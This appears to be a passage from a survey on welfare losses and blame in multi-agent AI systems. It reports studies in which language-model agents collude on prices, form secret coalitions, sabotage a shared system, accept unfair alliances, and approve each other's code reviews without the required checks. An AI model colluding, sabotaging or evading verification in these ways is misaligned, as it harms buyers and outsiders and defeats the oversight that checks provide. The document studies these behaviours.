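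The study does not measure what buyers gained, but in markets of this kind, when sellers profit less from collusion, buyers normally pay lower prices. Getting firms to use CURB is a harder problem. It changes how each seller's own algorithm learns, and a seller that profits from collusion has no reason to install it unless a regulator or platform requires it. CURB would also not affect turn-taking between the fleets, since they don't rely on threats.

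#### One seller who does not join in

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, by Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), studies what happens to a cartel of AI agents when a person starts setting one seller's prices. In the model, N sellers each set a price between 0 and 1 in every round, and the seller with the lowest price makes the sale. The product costs nothing to make, so competition pushes the price towards 0. The AI agents play an equilibrium of the repeated game, which can keep the price as high as 1. The person follows a no-regret strategy, as defined in the second section.

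If the person replaces an agent that earns no more than the median profit, the average price falls to at most (ln N + 1) / N, apart from an error that shrinks over time. This limit is 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred. With only two sellers it is 0.85, which offers buyers little protection. The result assumes that the remaining agents keep their strategies. If they can detect the switch and adapt, the price can stay high in a market of any size.

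Experiments with people have given mixed results. Collina and colleagues cite two laboratory studies in which prices rose as more sellers used AI agents, and another in which prices in mixed markets could fall below those in markets with only human sellers.

In Collina and colleagues' model, a sale takes place at every price, so a higher price only moves value from buyers to sellers. There is no welfare shortfall even when welfare includes every party's payoff, so a study of collusion should report the buyers' payoff separately.

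### Language models as sellers

Language models can collude on price without any training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had models set prices for competing firms. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), the models set prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) adds that apparently harmless phrases in the prompt changed how much they colluded.

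Cahyono later tried the same prompts on GPT-6-Luna, a much newer model, to study how collusion ends. He gave up because even agents with no shared history did not start out competing.

#### A market for metal

In Agrawal, Teo and colleagues' *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer. In each round, every agent could offer to trade one lot, and the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. The sellers could message one another, except in a comparison condition. In other conditions, the sellers' prompt included a message from their chief executive threatening to shut them down if margins were poor, or a warning that a regulator was monitoring their messages.

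Each trade creates 20 dollars of value at any price from 80 to 100, so a high price lowers total welfare only if it prevents trades. Dividing the sellers' total profit by their average profit per lot estimates the number of lots sold, and multiplying that number by 100 minus the price estimates the buyers' gain. The published figures are averages, and dividing one average by another is imprecise, so the last two columns below are approximate.

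| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) | Buyers' gain (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | 87.71 | 613 | 79 | 980 |
| Messages allowed | 90.52 | 451 | 43 | 410 |
| Messages and a regulator | 86.24 | 365 | 58 | 800 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | 96.26 | 378 | 23 | 90 |
| Messages, regulator and pressure | 96.16 | 450 | 28 | 110 |

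When sellers could exchange messages, they asked for higher and more similar prices, which Agrawal and colleagues interpret as collusion. But they earned less in total than sellers who could not communicate, and the buyers probably lost more than half of their gain. At most 150 lots could have been traded, worth a total of 3,000 dollars to buyers and sellers, and the estimates suggest that the markets with messages realised only about 29% of that value.

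The sellers therefore seem to have held out for prices that many buyers refused, although the data are noisy. Each condition had only about ten sessions, and the 95% interval for sellers' profit runs from 381 to 521 with messages and from 385 to 919 without. If the estimates are right, communication increased both the sellers' players-only shortfall and the all-parties shortfall, which means an attempt at collusion can harm outsiders without benefiting anyone.

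The regulator's warning lowered prices when the sellers were under no other pressure, but it made almost no difference when the chief executive was also threatening to shut them down.

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between the two valuations, as the competitive price. This is a convention, because with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would clear the market. An average price of $90.52 is therefore weak evidence of collusion by itself, and the change caused by communication is more informative.

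### Coalitions within a team

In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, all the agents are supposed to work for the same objective as they assign software tasks, schedule meetings or arrange patient transfers between hospitals. The agents discuss the problem in messages, then each chooses its actions, and the researchers compare the result with the best attainable one. The researchers then give two of the agents a private channel and observe whether the pair starts to favour itself.

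One measure of collusion is *coalition advantage*, the average regret of the agents outside the pair minus the average regret of the pair. An agent's regret is how much more reward it could have earned by changing its own action while everyone else's stayed the same. A positive coalition advantage means the pair did better relative to its options than the other agents did relative to theirs. A separate language model also rates the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

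Coalition advantage, as defined here, would not capture harm to outsiders. Buyers and villagers make no choices in the game, so their regret is always zero. In the two-firm cartel, each firm has a regret of 2.25 because it could gain that much by cheating, so the coalition advantage is negative even though the buyers have lost 14.

The next table shows how many of the 19 models changed after receiving the private channel. The pair had either its ordinary instructions or instructions to maximise its own joint reward.

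| Instructions to the pair | Coalition advantage rose | Collusion rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without prompting when they have a private channel. The count of 11 out of 19 gives this little support, because about half of the models would show some increase by chance even if the channel had no effect. The evidence for collusion under instructions is much stronger.

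In the hospital task, the researchers told a coalition of agents to pursue its own reward, and varied whether the coalition included the agent in charge of shared supplies. Coalitions with this agent usually gained an advantage over the others. The whole system still came as close to its optimum as it did without collusion, so a monitor that tracked only the total would have missed the collusion.

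When the coalition instead aimed to damage the system, even if this also harmed the coalition, the whole system's normalised shortfall rose from at most 0.09 to between 0.16 and 0.30. Control over shared supplies made the sabotage more effective.

#### Accepting an unfair advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether language models would join a secret alliance they were free to decline. They used two four-player games. In *Liar's Bar*, players put cards face down and make claims about them, and a player who loses a challenge risks elimination. In *Cleanup*, players collect apples that stop growing unless someone cleans a polluted river, and they can briefly freeze their neighbours.

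Before play, an agent was offered either a private channel or secret strategic advice to share with a partner of its choice. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. The tool became active only if the partner also accepted.

Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, without calling them unfair, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel in 58% of cases and the advice in 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel in 100% of cases and the advice in 49%. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. The refusals seem to have depended more on the word "unfair" than on the tools' effects on other players.

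Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused tools that the offer described as fair and available to everyone, so its refusals were not a reliable sign of concern for the others. Some models' choices depended on the instructions. Without an explicit goal of maximising survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the secret advice 14% of the time, down from 100%, but it still always accepted the private channel.

Accepting an offer does not by itself harm anyone. GPT-4.1 usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for the secret advice, and Claude refused, so only 3% of these offers led to an active alliance. To measure the effects, Zeng and Rudzicz ran full games with four small open models. Alliance members coordinated against the other players, which produced lasting score gaps and a less equal distribution of rewards. Because the victims are players, players-only welfare includes their losses, though the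 alliance's gains may offset them.

### Collusion that outlasts its incentive

If incentives cause collusion, removing them should end it. Cahyono tested this with pairs of language-model agents that checked each other's code. A rule required each agent to see the complete record of its partner's tests before accepting the work. The records were far too long for the message limit, so the rule allowed agents only to reject. But the agents earned points for verdicts that matched the actual quality of the work, and accepting usually earned more.

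An episode counted as collusive if both agents accepted. Cahyono waited until a pair had colluded twice, saved its history, and then resumed from that history under different conditions. He did this with 15 pairs from each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Condition after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
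|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward was necessary to start the collusion, since pairs that never received it did not collude. After that, the agents' memories kept it going. Stopping the reward and wiping both memories ended it completely, while deleting only the past messages, the private notes or the reasons for earlier verdicts usually didn't.

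Replacing one of the two agents had mixed effects. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer always rejected, but the remaining agent still accepted in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued and the newcomer was the same model, collusion returned within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. When both agents were new, collusion emerged within five episodes in 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs. Q-learning sellers, by contrast, tend to stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because each has learned to respond to a particular partner.

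The most effective remedy was lifting the message limit, which made it possible to follow the rule. When Cahyono did this and planted faults in one agent's work, the partners that had colluded accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

This study uses a rule as its baseline, and the harm falls on whoever relies on the checks. The agents' rewards do not include that harm, and Cahyono does not estimate how much the unverified approvals would have harmed them. Some of those approvals may have been harmless, because the agents earned points only when the verdict was correct. Classifying these pairs as colluding under the payoff test would therefore require a value for the lost assurance.

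## Tracing the loss to particular agents

A welfare shortfall describes a whole outcome, but people fine, blame or redesign particular agents. When both agents in the game with a yield of 10 are greedy, all-parties welfare is −2 instead of 12, a shortfall of 14. Each agent's contribution to the shortfall can be calculated in several ways, which give different numbers.

The simplest way to trace the loss to an agent is to change that agent's action and keep everything else the same. If agent 1 had been modest, welfare would have been 11, so its greed lowered welfare by 13. The same is true of agent 2. These *counterfactual contributions* add up to 26, nearly twice the loss, because either agent alone could have prevented the breakdown and the method counts the whole breakdown against each of them.

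Starting from mutual modesty gives the opposite error. If one agent turns greedy, welfare falls by only 1, so the two agents' contributions add up to 2. The other 12 units of the loss occur only when both agents are greedy.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages how much each agent adds to welfare over all the orders in which the agents could switch to modesty. If agent 1 switches first, it raises welfare by 13, from −2 to 11, and agent 2 then adds 1. If agent 2 switches first, it adds 13 and agent 1 adds 1. Each agent's share is therefore 7. The shares always add up to the full shortfall, here 14, because every order leads from the actual outcome to the optimum. But calculating them requires knowing welfare at every combination of switches, which means 4 combinations for two agents and 1,024 for ten.

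Tracing the loss to particular agents also requires a reference action for each agent. When all parties count, mutual modesty is the only optimum, so the reference is clear. When only the players count, there are two optima, with a different agent greedy in each. If the reference is the optimum in which agent 1 is greedy, only agent 2 acted differently, so agent 2 accounts for the whole players-only shortfall of 9. Using the other optimum attributes it all to agent 1. An even split of 4.5 each doesn't follow from the payoffs, though it seems fair.

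The counterfactual figure of 13 is useful to a developer who can repair one agent and expects the other to stay greedy. It would mislead a developer who can repair both, because repairing both raises welfare by 14, not 26. The Shapley value is suited to dividing a fixed total among the agents.

In this game, the choice of method doesn't affect what each agent owes the outsiders. The outsiders get 6, 2 or −2 depending on whether zero, one or two agents are greedy, so each greedy demand reduces their payoff by 4 whatever the other agent does. Every method therefore assigns each agent 4 of the outsiders' total loss of 8. The village by the lake could claim compensation from both fleets without first establishing which of them caused the breakdown. The methods differ only over the players' own payoffs, because turning greedy adds 3 to the pair's total if the other agent is modest and subtracts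 9 if the other agent is greedy.

### Charges that deter greed

Suppose an authority makes each agent pay its Shapley share of the shortfall after every round. A lone greedy agent would pay 1 and keep 5, which is more than the 3 it would get from a modest demand. One-sided greed therefore remains an equilibrium. The payment does reduce greed in the mixed equilibrium, where each agent is now greedy one time in six instead of half the time.

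The charge is too low because the shortfall is the outsiders' loss of 4 minus the greedy agent's gain of 3. The agent already counts its own gain when choosing its demand. For it to weigh the full effects of that demand, the charge has to equal the loss to everybody else.

The *Clarke charge*, named after the economist Edward Clarke, measures the loss each participant imposes on the others. It is part of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which participants report how much each outcome is worth to them and the mechanism selects the outcome with the highest total. Each participant then pays the highest total the others could have had if the mechanism had ignored that participant's report, minus the total the others get from the chosen outcome. In an auction with two bidders who value an object at 100 and 90, the higher bidder wins and pays 90, which is what the object would have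 been worth to the other bidder.

This charge gives each participant a reason to report its values honestly. A participant's net payoff is its own value for the chosen outcome plus the others' value for it, minus a number that its own report can't affect. The two values add up to social welfare, so the participant does best when the mechanism maximises social welfare, and an honest report lets the mechanism do so.

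In the yield game, the result depends on who submits reports. If only the two agents do, the mechanism makes one of them greedy. That agent pays 3 because its rival gets 3 instead of 6, but it pays nothing for the outsiders' loss of 4. If the outsiders submit a report too, the mechanism selects mutual modesty. The agents then pay nothing and the outsiders pay 3, because without the outsiders' report the agents would have had 9 together instead of 6. Even after this payment, the outsiders are better off than under one-sided greed.

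Ng and colleagues describe a similar problem in trade between a buyer and a seller. Under the standard Clarke charge, a seller who keeps a good that the buyer values less must pay the buyer's valuation, even though the seller already owned the good. This happens because the charge measures how one participant's presence affects the others and ignores prior rights, which also determined who paid whom in Coase's argument. Ng and colleagues give two ways to avoid this payment, and both require the mechanism to subsidise trades.

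A VCG mechanism with honest reports would never select a breakdown, but its formula can still be used to calculate a penalty after one occurs. When both agents are greedy, for each agent, the other agent and the outsiders have a total of −2, and the most they could have had is 9. Each agent's penalty is therefore 11. The table compares this penalty with the other two methods.

| Method | Each agent, both greedy | Total, both greedy | A lone greedy agent |
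|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual contribution | 13 | 26 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Clarke formula | 11 | 22 | 4 |

With the Clarke penalty, an agent does better by being modest whatever its opponent does. Against a modest opponent, the agent gets 3 by being modest and 2 by being greedy. Against a greedy opponent, it gets 2 by being modest and −11 by being greedy. The penalties for a breakdown add up to more than the shortfall, but they don't have to equal it to deter greed. One drawback is that a modest agent is penalized 1 when its opponent is greedy, because the formula compares the outcome with one in which the opponent is modest too.

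### Pricing harm between learning agents

An agent's action today can harm others much later, so a charge based only on today's payoffs may be too low. Ng and colleagues extend the VCG mechanism to agents that learn and plan over many steps. At each step, every agent submits a value for each possible combination of the agents' actions. The mechanism selects the combination with the highest total value, carries it out and charges each agent by the Clarke formula. Each submitted value should include the agent's expected future rewards minus its expected future charges.

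In one of their examples, a factory makes one unit of a product in each of two rounds. Three agents value a unit at 100, 80 and 60, and the one with the lowest value arrives only in the second round. The other two get the units and pay 60 each. The agent served in the first round pays even though the latecomer couldn't have used that unit, because otherwise the other early agent would have taken it and left the second unit for the latecomer.

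Ng and colleagues prove that honest reports are each agent's best reply to honest reports from the others, assuming that the agents fully understand their environment and the mechanism. Without that understanding, reports can be wrong. In another example, a treasure worth 100 to one agent and 90 to another lies at the end of a tunnel that only one of them can enter. An agent that plans only 50 steps ahead will wrongly report a value of zero if the treasure is 100 steps away. The mechanism can also send the wrong agent if only one of them anticipates the charge. This happens if the agent that values the treasure at 100 subtracts the 90 it expects to pay and reports 10, while the other reports 90.

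Real agents don't have this knowledge. Ng and colleagues propose that each agent learn one model of the environment and another of the charges, which depend on the other agents' preferences and strategies. They also survey a method in which the mechanism does the learning. This method begins with a period of exploration, because calculating an agent's charge requires an estimate of how the others would have fared without that agent.

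They simulated part of this with two oil refineries bidding for 15,000 daily pollution permits, sold in five lots by second-price auction. The refineries either bid the full immediate value of each lot or used Q-learning with one of three rewards.

| How the refineries bid | Average price per permit |
|---|---|
| Full immediate value of each lot | about $750 |
| Learning to maximise own profit | about $100 |
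| Learning to maximise joint profit | $0 |
| Learning to raise own profit and lower the rival's | about $550 |

The refineries that maximised their joint profit learned to collude without communicating. The permits still capped emissions at 15,000 tons a day, so collusion changed the permit price but not the amount of pollution. The price is therefore a poor measure of the harm. Ng and colleagues put the damage at $190 per ton, but a second-price auction charges a refinery only what the permits are worth to its rival.

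Enforcement is another limitation. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could impose these charges on powerful agents outside platforms designed for the purpose.

### When owners delegate to agents

The calculations so far assume that an agent's payoffs match what its owner wants. If the two differ, an agent can pursue its own objective perfectly and still cause a loss. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study games in which each person, called a *principal*, delegates all choices to a software agent. Principals and agents each have their own payoffs for every outcome.

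Sourbut and colleagues call the social optimum *maximal welfare*. *Ideal welfare* is what the players would have if all of them could get their favourite outcomes at once, which is often impossible. The principals' *welfare regret* is their shortfall from maximal welfare. (Welfare here is the average payoff instead of the sum.)

In one example, two self-driving cars can each take a motorway, worth 6 to the car, or a beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same route, congestion reduces each car's welfare by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront road. Averaged over the two cars, ideal welfare is 6, but maximal welfare is 4, with one car on each road. This gap of 2 comes from conflicting preferences, and no choice of routes could close it. The motorway is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so self-interested cars both take it and average 3. This leaves a regret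 of 1, which cooperation could remove.

Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each running from 0 to 1, to locate the source of a loss:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control of one agent | Similarity between the agent's preferences and its principal's | How close the agent comes to its best reply |
| Cooperation among all agents | Similarity among the agents' preferences | How far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards the optimum |

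They prove that any of the four can vary while the other three stay fixed. They also prove that perfect control, where every agent shares its principal's preferences and plays its best reply, does not prevent large welfare losses. For any fraction below 1, there is a game with a single equilibrium where, even under perfect control, the principals lose that fraction of the range between the lowest and the ideal welfare.

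A Prisoner's Dilemma with extreme payoffs shows how this can happen. Suppose each principal gets 100 if both agents cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its principal gets 101 and the other principal gets 0. Whatever the other agent does, an agent gains 1 for its principal by defecting, so both defect. Average welfare is then 1 instead of 100, a loss of 98% of the payoff range from 0 to 101. Neither agent has disobeyed its principal or made a mistake.

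A large welfare shortfall is weak evidence that any single agent made a large error, because small errors can also cause one. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games every equilibrium gives all players their favourite outcome, but welfare can fall almost to its minimum when agents' choices are only slightly worse than their best responses.

The four measures give different values for a breakdown in the yield game depending on the strategies behind it. If both agents chose to be greedy without randomising, each made its worst reply to the other, getting 0 when modesty would have brought 3, so each agent's individual capability is 0. If both randomised as in the mixed equilibrium, each played a best reply and was unlucky. Each agent's individual capability is then 1, but the pair is at its worst equilibrium, so its collective capability is 0. An investigator who sees only one breakdown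 can't tell which case occurred.

#### Why alignment and cooperation are not quite enough

In *Cooperation and Alignment in Delegation Games*, a plain-language account of the work, Sourbut (2024) explains that the team expected perfect alignment and perfect cooperation to guarantee maximal welfare for the principals, but could prove only that the outcome would be Pareto efficient. The missing condition is *calibration*, meaning that the agents give each principal the same relative weight as the welfare measure does.

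Suppose the village has an agent too, and the developer of fleet 1's agent has doubled the scale of that agent's rewards. Total reward is now highest when only fleet 1 is greedy (see the section on computing the shortfall), so three perfectly cooperative agents would choose that outcome. Each agent has the same preferences as its principal, but the principals' total welfare is 11 instead of 12.

The main theorem bounds the principals' regret by a sum of terms for misaligned agents, agents' mistakes, failures to cooperate and poor calibration. This bound can be well above the actual loss, so its terms don't show how much of the loss came from each source. The cooperation terms also apply to the whole group, so calculating a figure for each agent still requires a method such as the Shapley value.

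Sourbut and colleagues tested the theorem on random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals' average welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in small games. In larger games, with up to 1,000 outcomes, the theorem's limit was further from the actual regret.

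They also tried to estimate the measures from limited observations. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because judging capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved, which agents of fixed ability may never show. Their method needs observations of the agents acting alone and together to separate individual from collective capability. Sourbut adds that when nobody knows the true optimum, the calculated regret is only a lower bound.

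### When no single change would have helped

Suppose three fleets trawl a spawning ground that can survive trawling by one fleet but not by two, and its destruction lowers the total welfare of the lake's users by 12. If any one fleet had stayed away, the other two would still have destroyed the ground. Each fleet's counterfactual contribution is therefore zero, although together they caused the whole loss. The Shapley value assigns 4 to each fleet, because if the fleets withdraw in random order, the second to withdraw saves the ground, and each has a one-in-three chance of being second.

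Elections raise the same problem. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made a difference. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve it by counting the fewest other actions that would have to change for the agent's own action to become decisive. If that number is N, the agent's *degree of responsibility* is 1 / (N + 1). In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before a given voter's choice became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so those voters each have a degree of 1. For each trawler, N is 1, so its degree is 1/2.

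Unlike shares, these degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1. The six winning voters have a combined responsibility of 6 for one result, whereas the Shapley value would give each of them a sixth. A degree of responsibility can show that an action was crucial, which a share of a sixth does not. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the degree of responsibility agrees qualitatively with how people allocate responsibility.

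The degree also depends on how one describes the event. In the yield game, each greedy agent has a degree of 1 for the breakdown, since either could have prevented it. For the event "welfare fell below 12", each has a degree of ½, because welfare would still have been 11 if only one agent had been modest. Under the definition, an event either happens or doesn't, so one has to measure the size of the loss separately.

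*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that considers what is normal, because norms affect which actions people call causes. If fleet 2 has always made greedy demands and fleet 1 has just started, people may call fleet 1's change the cause of the breakdown, even though the two demands had the same effect.

#### What the agent could foresee

Responsibility in this sense assumes full knowledge of the facts. Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect its action to have, given its beliefs beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman considers all ten rifles equally likely to have the live bullets,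 each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

An agent judged only by its own beliefs could escape blame by remaining ignorant. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow the calculation to use what the agent should have believed. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is zero by the doctor's own beliefs, but much higher if the danger was well documented and the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure.

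If an agent in the yield game demands 6 and believes its opponent will be greedy with probability p, its degree of blame for a breakdown is p. The expected loss, which weights each possible loss by its probability, also accounts for size. Choosing greed over modesty causes a loss of 13 if the opponent is greedy and 1 if it is modest, so the expected loss is 13p + (1 − p), or 1 + 12p. At p = ½ this is 7, the same as the Shapley value, because averaging over two orders gives the opponent's greed and modesty equal weight. An agent with good reason to think p was only 0.1 has an expected loss of 2.2. If the opponent had announced a greedy demand and the agent ignored it, the appropriate figure is close to 13.

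Like collusion, harm to a particular person depends on a baseline, usually what that person would have got if the agent had taken some default action. Each greedy fleet harms the village by 4 if the default is to be modest, but does no harm if the default is to be greedy. Whether an agent ought to do more than the default is a separate question. With the three trawlers, each fleet's individual harm is zero even if the agreed default is to stay away, so none of the three would count as harmful under a test that changes one action at a time.

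Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, both of which they consider necessary for moral judgement. A high degree of blame therefore doesn't mean that an agent acted wrongly. A fleet that demanded 6 to feed a starving town would get the same degree of blame as one that demanded 6 for profit.

#### Blaming a group

Each trawler's crew could truthfully argue that staying away would have changed nothing. The argument fails for the three crews together if they could have talked to each other. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, point out that an earlier definition for single agents misses cases in which a group could easily have coordinated on a different outcome. They define blameworthiness for groups and use the Shapley value to divide it among the members.

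In the trawling example, suppose a group's blame is the loss it could have prevented. No fleet could have prevented any of the loss alone, but any two, or all three, could have prevented the loss of 12. The Shapley value is again 4 per fleet. If only fleets 1 and 2 had radios, only that pair could have coordinated. Each of them would then get 6 of the blame and fleet 3 would get none, although all three did the same thing.

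## Should losses to others count against an agent?

Dividing a loss among agents assumes that it should count against them. An owner might object that an agent's job is to serve its owner, and that laws and markets should protect everyone else. In the game with a yield of 10, the question is whether to mark down fleet 1's agent for the 4 units that the village loses because of its greedy demand.

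### Costs missing from an agent's score

The economist Arthur Pigou made the classic case for counting such losses in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was a railway whose engines throw sparks that burn the surrounding woods. If the railway doesn't pay for the woods, its accounts can show a profit even when the trains do more damage than they are worth. An agent's score leaves out losses to others in the same way if it counts only the owner's payoff. When fleet 1's agent switches from modest to greedy play against a modest partner, its score rises from 3 to 6 although total welfare falls by 1, so training agents on that score will make them greedier.

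Pigou proposed taxing harm to others, and an agent that already pays such a tax doesn't need to count the harm again. Counting it twice can reduce total welfare. Suppose a catch would earn a fleet 6 and cost the village 4. With a tax of 4, the fleet keeps 2 and takes the catch, which raises total welfare by 2. If the fleet's agent also subtracts the village's 4, it gets −2 and turns the catch down. An agent should therefore count only the losses it doesn't already pay for. Between software agents, that may be most losses, since often nobody has the authority to tax the agents or the information to set the rate.

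### Many copies of one agent

A company may sell the same agent to thousands of owners, so a harm too small to notice in one transaction can add up. But the benefits add up too, so repetition alone can't turn a net gain into a net loss. If each transaction earns the owner 3 cents and costs a stranger 1 cent, a million transactions earn the owners $30,000 and cost strangers $10,000.

It can do so if the copies' choices interact. A developer who sets one copy's behaviour sets them all, so "what if everybody did that?" is a practical question. Suppose both fleets use the same agent, and each copy independently makes a greedy demand with probability q. Average welfare is then 3(1 + q − 2q²) for each fleet and 12 − 2q − 12q² for all parties together.

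| How q is chosen | q | Each fleet | Village | All-parties welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium of separate agents | ½ | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Best for the developer's two customers | ¼ | 3.375 | 4 | 10.75 |
| Best for everyone | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

A developer who cared only about the two fleets would still choose less greed than separate agents do in the mixed equilibrium, because greedy copies clash with each other. This would raise the village's payoff from 2 to 4. It would reach 6 only if the developer also cared about the village.

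### Cases that rules cannot separate

Taxes and contracts work only if someone can write a rule for the harm and prove when it has occurred. Huang and colleagues argue that no realistic set of rules can cover every case, and that agents must therefore give weight to other people's welfare.

Their model groups the possible states of the world into *cells*. A rule can depend on which cell occurs but not on the state within it. A cell is *incontractible* if no single combination of actions is best in every state it contains. Suppose a lake is full at 100 tonnes of fish, the fish left after each month's catch multiply by either 1.5 or 2.5, and no rule can depend on which factor applies. The largest catch that lets the lake refill is 33 tonnes in the first case and 60 in the second, so any fixed quota is wrong in at least one of them.

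The *cooperation gap* under a set of rules is the expected difference between welfare at the social optimum and welfare at the best Nash equilibrium of self-interested agents. Like the price of stability, it uses the best equilibrium, but a designer can improve the game first.

The main theorem is that the gap is positive under every available set of rules. It assumes *strict incontractibility*, which means that under any such rules there is a positive probability of a state in which no optimal outcome is an equilibrium. The best equilibrium is worse than the optimum in those states and no better than it in the others, so the average difference is positive.

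The proof is so short that the argument depends almost entirely on the assumption. Huang and colleagues give two conditions that make the assumption true in games where an agent always gains by defecting. In one, some defection leaves the same evidence as good conduct, so any fine or reward applies equally to both and the temptation remains. In the other, the temptation is larger than the biggest penalty anyone can impose. Both conditions seem common. The assumption fails if parties can verify everything relevant and make unlimited payments depend on it.

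The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that contracts can often work even when the parties can't describe future events in advance. If the parties can forecast their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, they can write a contract about payoffs instead of events. Other economists doubt that real parties can meet these conditions.

#### How large the gap is

A positive gap can still be very small. In their tests, Huang and colleagues add hidden effort to the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a player can cooperate or defect with high or low effort. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, their formulas give a player the following payoffs once a contract has forced both sides to cooperate.

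| | Other makes high effort | Other makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2.67 | 2.17 |
| Low effort | 3 | 2 |

Total welfare is highest, at 5.33, when both players exert high effort. A contract can't secure this, because each player gains 0.33 by slacking and nobody can prove the slacking. But if one player slacks, the other does better by working, so there is an equilibrium in which one works and one slacks, with a total of 5.17. Without a contract, both would defect, for a total of 1.33. The best contract here recovers 96% of the possible improvement, and the unavoidable gap is 3% of the optimum.

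#### Agents that value the total

To close the gap, Huang and colleagues propose agents that maximise their own payoff plus λ times total welfare, the formula Apt and Schäfer use for the selfishness level. In the example, slacking gains a player 0.33 and lowers total welfare by 0.17, so a λ of 2 is enough to prevent it. Huang and colleagues also prove that any efficient equilibrium among self-interested agents remains an equilibrium when this weight is added.

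To close the gap, agents need to know what the contract leaves out. A fleet that doesn't know whether the fish stock will multiply by 1.5 or 2.5 can't choose the right catch, however much it values total welfare.

Huang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in 27,000 single-round games built on the stories of Cobben and colleagues. The table shows how often the models reached the optimum when effort was hidden.

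| Instructions and game | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| Neither, Prisoner's Dilemma | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Prosocial, Prisoner's Dilemma | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Selfish, Stag Hunt | 15.1% | 16.7% | 32.1% |
| Neither, Stag Hunt | 28.1% | 94.4% | 82.4% |
| Prosocial, Stag Hunt | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.7% |

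With enforced contracts, selfish models fell short of the prosocial ones by about 60 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 68 in Stag Hunt. When there was no hidden effort, the gap was 16 points in both games and could have been due to chance. The contracts produced cooperation in 82% of cases in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 98% in Stag Hunt, but the models often held back effort.

These percentages overstate the welfare loss because every miss counts the same, regardless of size. Payoffs under enforced contracts were 63% of what prosocial agents earned without contracts in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 87% in Stag Hunt. Models that were not told to be selfish or prosocial also came close to the optimum under contracts that nobody enforced, so much of the measured gap depends on telling the models to be selfish.

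In 900 runs of the fishing simulation GovSim, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tonnes and kept the lake going for four months longer. The sustainable maximum is 600 tonnes when the lake's growth is fixed. Unenforced contracts added about 30 tonnes. Enforced contracts reduced the catch by 28 tonnes under fixed growth, because the models set very low quotas and renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract was inefficient. A perfect contract was available, so this loss came from poor drafting and is not evidence for the theorem. When growth varied between 1.5 and 2.5, prosocial agents still caught 109 tonnes more than selfish ones.

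The prosocial prompt in GovSim told each agent that its reward was the whole group's catch. The tests therefore show what agents with that goal can achieve, but not whether training can reliably instil it. The group included only players, so the tests also don't show whether such agents would avoid harming outsiders.

#### Exploitation by selfish agents

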